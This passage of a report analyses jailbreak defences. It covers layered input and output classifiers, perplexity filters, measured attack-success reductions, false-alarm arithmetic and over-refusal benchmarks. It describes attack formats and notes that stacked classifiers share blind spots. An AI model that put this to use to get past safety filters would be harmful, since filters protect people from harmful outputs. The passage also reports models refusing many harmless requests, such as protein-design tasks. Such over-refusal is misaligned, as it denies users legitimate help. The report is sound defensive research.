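Here F is the effort needed to find the jailbreak, and N is the number of harmful answers the attacker obtains before the developer blocks it. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours. If the attacker gets 1,000 answers from it, the search time averages 2.4 minutes per answer. If the developer blocks it after ten answers, the average rises to four hours. A defence that makes jailbreaks harder to find is therefore much more useful when combined with monitoring that quickly detects their use. As with rapid response, this helps less when a single answer could cause great harm.

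### Combining defences

A developer can also combine several different defences so that the same prompt must get past all of them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of 15 defences that screen the prompt, alter it or screen the answer. They began with 19 single-message attacks that need no access to the model's internals.

Each group of similar attacks had its own limit on attempts per request, from 5 to 80, and a request counted as jailbroken if any attempt worked.

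They then selected five attacks that worked well on undefended models. They left out role-play personas because these succeeded on only 0% or 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than the same requests sent plainly. An attack that hides the request in a longer structured text succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so testing only personas would have made both models look safe.

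The table shows the relative reduction in attack success, averaged over the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

| Defence | Average reduction in ASR |
|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 18.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard | 54.0% |
| Larger input classifier | 70.1% |
| Prompt-Guard and the larger input classifier | 82.3% |
| The same pair with two output classifiers | 94.6% |
| The same four with a self-reminder and a third output classifier | 97.4% |

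Combining defences helped, but their weaknesses overlapped. The two input classifiers together reduced attack success by 82.3%, and the two output classifiers, tested separately, reduced it by 83.7%. If an attack's chance of passing one pair were independent of its chance of passing the other, all four classifiers together should have reduced success by about 97.1%. The actual reduction was 94.6%, which leaves nearly twice as much of the original attack success as that estimate. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows that a developer can't multiply the failure rates of separate defences, because some attacks are hard for several classifiers at once.

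Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences: the last two in the table and a lighter one that pairs Prompt-Guard with WildGuard, another input classifier. They also tested these combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using a mostly different set of 200 harmful requests. Average reductions in attack success ranged from 84.8% to 100%. The test used the same five attacks, so it does not show whether the combinations hold against new formats.

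The two larger combinations also blocked between 7.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound unsafe, while the lighter one blocked 1.2%. Without a defence, the same models rejected none of these prompts. The largest combination added 2.16 seconds to an average answer from Llama 3 8B. The four classifiers added 0.48 seconds, and the lighter combination added no delay.

The main weakness of the evidence is that Luo and Han chose attacks for their success on undefended models, which they acknowledge may leave out attacks aimed at particular defences. They also excluded multi-turn attacks and the strongest commercial models, on which attack success was close to zero in pilot runs. Their results support combining defences against known single-message attacks, but don't show how well the combinations would work against attackers like Nasr and colleagues.

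Layering defences could still make an adaptive attacker's work harder. A prompt disguised well enough to pass an input classifier may be too confusing for the main model to answer, and if the model does answer clearly, an output classifier has something recognisable to block. The attacker needs one prompt that overcomes all of these obstacles, which is easier to find if the layers share a blind spot. To measure the benefit of layering, researchers would need to compare the effort attackers need to defeat the whole combination with the effort they need to defeat each layer alone.

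## What do attack-specific defences cost users with harmless requests?

An attack-specific defence can refuse a harmless request, make the answer worse by altering the prompt, or add delay and computing costs.

Wrongful refusals affect a few users, while delay usually affects everyone. The largest combination of defences that Luo and Han recommend would add 2.16 seconds per answer, or 600 hours of waiting over a million requests. It also keeps extra models totalling 43.1 billion parameters in memory, compared with 7.1 billion for their lighter combination.

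In Luo and Han's tests, two defences that altered the prompt lowered answer quality more, and attack success less, than Prompt-Guard, which screens the prompt without changing it. They measured quality with AlpacaEval on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. A self-reminder lowered the quality score by an average of 6.7% and attack success by 18.1%. Adding a string of text optimised to resist jailbreaks lowered quality by 16.3% and attack success by only 2.2%. Prompt-Guard lowered quality by 0.8% and attack success by 54.0%. The attack figures come from two older models, so comparing them with the quality figures gives only a rough picture. Summarising the prompt may reduce quality even more, since it took over two points off GPT-4's MT-Bench score in the persuasion study.

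### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is high

Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks, and a filter blocks 99% of the attacks but also 1% of the harmless requests. It would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate if the filter still blocks 99 attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks as a share of blocked requests |
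|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 50% |

A filter that caught all 100 attacks would stop only one more, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would let through about 9,000 more harmless requests. Blocking 100 harmless requests for every attack stopped is hard to justify if the attackers want insulting poems, but much easier if they want help making nerve agents.

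Even a low false-alarm rate is noticeable in long automated tasks. If a coding assistant sends 200 requests during a job, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of jobs will have at least one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step can stop a whole automated research process.

### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. If 5,000 of the million requests contain harmless encoded text and all 1,000 false alarms fall on them, the people sending those requests will have one in five blocked, even though the overall rate is only 0.1%.

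A format is good evidence of an attack only if few people use it for anything else, and most jailbreak formats have ordinary uses. Historians ask how people did things in the past. Translators paste text in languages that safety training barely covers, and novelists ask for unscrupulous characters. Programmers work with Base64, and developers fill long prompts with examples to teach a model a task.

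In the clearest measurement, Sangfor's filter blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play prompts until the company trained it on harmless examples in that format. Perplexity filters also risk blocking programmers and people writing in languages other than English, because their harmless text can score as high as an attack.

The evidence is less direct on how these defences affect historians and people who use encoded text. Training against past-tense attacks increased over-refusal, but neither that study nor the DecipherGuard study tested harmless prompts in the attack's format. Fine-tuning against many-shot attacks did little harm to models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

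### What the common measures miss

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval can easily miss rare refusals. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of requests has about a 45% chance of flagging none of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions. If a refusal that scores 1 replaces an answer that would have scored 9, the average over all 160 answers falls by only 0.05 points.

Borderline-request sets test directly for refusals, using harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (2023) is a handwritten set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 borderline prompts and includes 600 toxic ones so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

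These sets concentrate difficult cases, so they can reveal excessive caution with relatively few prompts. But a 10% refusal rate on OR-Bench doesn't mean that a model will refuse 10% of users' requests, since most people rarely write such prompts. The sets also focus on alarming words and subjects more than on attack formats, so a filter that blocked all Base64 could still get a perfect score on XSTest's safe prompts.

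Defences can rank differently depending on the benchmark. On GPT-5.4-mini, Luo and Han's largest combination improved the AlpacaEval score by 1.4% but blocked 7.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. Their lighter combination blocked 1.2% of those prompts but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 6.3%.

Luo and Han suggest that the self-reminder in the largest combination led to clearer answers, which could raise the average more than a few refusals lowered it. The lighter combination contains only input classifiers, which don't alter the prompts they allow. Most of its AlpacaEval loss therefore presumably came from blocking ordinary instructions, which XSTest doesn't contain.

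Refusal rates on real traffic better reflect what users experience. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100,000 WildChat prompts as a stand-in for real traffic. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3% of them, compared with 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the prompts may be harmful, so these rates may include justified refusals. Beam had been less willing to answer harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but its refusal rate on this broader sample was not unusually high.

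The WildChat sample includes only single-message English prompts of up to 5,000 words. It therefore leaves out many of the people most exposed to format-based defences, such as those who write in other languages or use very long prompts.

Some answers to harmless requests leave out part of what the user needs, and a count of outright refusals misses them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which introduces a 580-prompt test set and a set of multi-turn conversations, treats partial refusal as a separate category. In Weidener and colleagues' study of 19 models, 20.0% of responses to harmless protein-design requests were strict refusals, and roughly another 18% were incomplete or evasive.

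### Over-refusal on recent models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran ten public test suites on six models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judges from different model families agreed. The table shows refusals written by the models themselves on three sets of harmless prompts. FalseReject is a newer set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

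| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard section | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal much about these models, which each refused between one and seven prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* noted in 2025 that the test might be too easy. The two harder sets still show large differences.

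The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across all ten suites, which included harmful prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% under a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases and 20.9% according to the judges. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, which tended to refuse more conversationally, the rate was 7.0% under the rule and 11.5% according to the judges.

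The table counts only written refusals and leaves out prompts that a provider's separate filter blocked. Only Opus 5 had a substantial number of blocked prompts. Its filter stopped 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which brings its combined rate to 23.6% and moves it from the lowest rate of the six models to the fourth lowest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model's over-refusal rates as among the lowest of any recent model. That fits Jordan's figures for written refusals but not the total, which includes requests blocked by filters. The difference matters to users because, as Jordan notes, they can sometimes reverse a model's refusal by continuing the conversation, but not a filter's block.

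Scientists can face much higher rates. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested three versions of each protein-design task, each with a different target protein. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, while the riskiest used one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin.

| Model | Harmless version refused | Riskiest version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
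| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Grok 4.20 distinguished the two versions best. Even the riskiest requests had a legitimate research framing, though, so refusing them wasn't necessarily right.

Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.5. Both models refused all the riskiest requests, so the extra caution brought no benefit on this test. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same policy reason. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects a filter more than case-by-case judgement by the model. Anthropic has since loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, so these rates may not apply to its newer models.

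In tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

All these figures measure the burden that whole safety systems currently place on users, but not how much of it comes from defences against particular jailbreak families. To measure that, a developer would have to run the same harmless requests with and without those defences.

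### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Developers can often reduce a filter's false alarms without retraining it. They score a large sample of harmless requests and set the blocking threshold so that only an acceptable share, such as 0.1%, scores above it. They then test separately how many attacks the filter still catches.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a large sample. If the true rate is 0.1%, a set of 250 harmless prompts, the size of XSTest's safe set, has only about a 22% chance of producing any false alarms. A sample of 100,000 would produce about 100, enough for a reasonable estimate.

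The rapid-response study offers some evidence that a defence can stop most attacks without refusing many more harmless requests. Its fine-tuned classifier still stopped most held-out jailbreak variants with a threshold chosen to keep refusals of WildChat prompts near their previous level.

A threshold that works on one kind of traffic can fail on another, which may be why the perplexity filter in the DecipherGuard study flagged so many harmless prompts. Checking the false-alarm rate separately for code, role-play and each major language would help a developer notice when one group gets most of the false alarms.

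### Using a stronger second check

A developer can also screen every request with a filter that uses little compute and have a stronger classifier review only the requests the filter flags. In the earlier example, the filter flags 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If the stronger classifier confirms 97 of those attacks and clears 95% of the harmless requests, the system blocks only about 500 harmless requests but misses two more attacks than the filter alone.

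Running the stronger check only on requests that the first check flags also saves compute. If the stronger check uses 100 times as much compute as the first, the average request uses about twice as much as it would with the first check alone, because only about 1% of requests need both. The main weakness is that an attack the first check misses never reaches the second.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers provide the best evidence on how much computing these defences use and how often they refuse requests. The final version, which has two stages, used a small fraction of the earlier systems' computing and refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same two-stage design.

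Jordan's OR-Bench results for Opus 5 show that a defence with two checks can still raise many false alarms on difficult prompts. The cost to users with harmless requests also depends on the rules about what to block. Opus 5's safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked at the time.

To measure the effect, Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model identify the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, and its classifiers caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests in a separate test. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the revised policy, so the result isn't evidence that the second check reduced false alarms.

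### Giving a safe partial answer

A model can answer the harmless part of a request instead of refusing outright. For example, it could explain how a type of fraud works without writing a message someone could use to commit it. This would help a journalist or a student, though perhaps not someone preparing realistic staff training.

Jordan provides indirect evidence that models could do this more often. It took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for explanations of the same topics. The models consistently answered 263 of the new versions. This shows that the models would discuss the topics, but not that the explanations would have satisfied the people asking.

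In Weidener and colleagues' analysis of 18 frontier models, half often gave incomplete or heavily qualified answers to the riskiest biology requests. A partial answer is a poor compromise if it omits detail that a legitimate researcher needs or includes enough to help an attacker. Developers therefore have to check both the usefulness and the safety of these answers, which a refusal rate can't measure.

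This option also works only if the request reaches a model. When an input classifier blocks a request, the developer can send it to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, but the user may then get a weaker answer to a harmless question.

### Verifying professionals

When a professional and a criminal send the same request, even a better classifier can't tell them apart, so a developer may need to know who is asking.

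Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program exempts approved security professionals from some of Opus 5's blocks, allowing work such as vulnerability research and bug bounty hunting. Business customers can also apply to have blocks removed for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. This suggests that verified access is practical enough to offer, but it doesn't show how many wrongful refusals such access prevents.

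The benefit of verification depends on how many eligible people apply and how long approval takes. Applicants also have to give up some privacy, and an attacker who takes over an approved account gains the same exemptions. Verification works best for jobs that people can document, such as security testing. It is much less practical for a student with a history question or an amateur novelist writing a villain, so they still depend on the filter to classify their harmless requests correctly.
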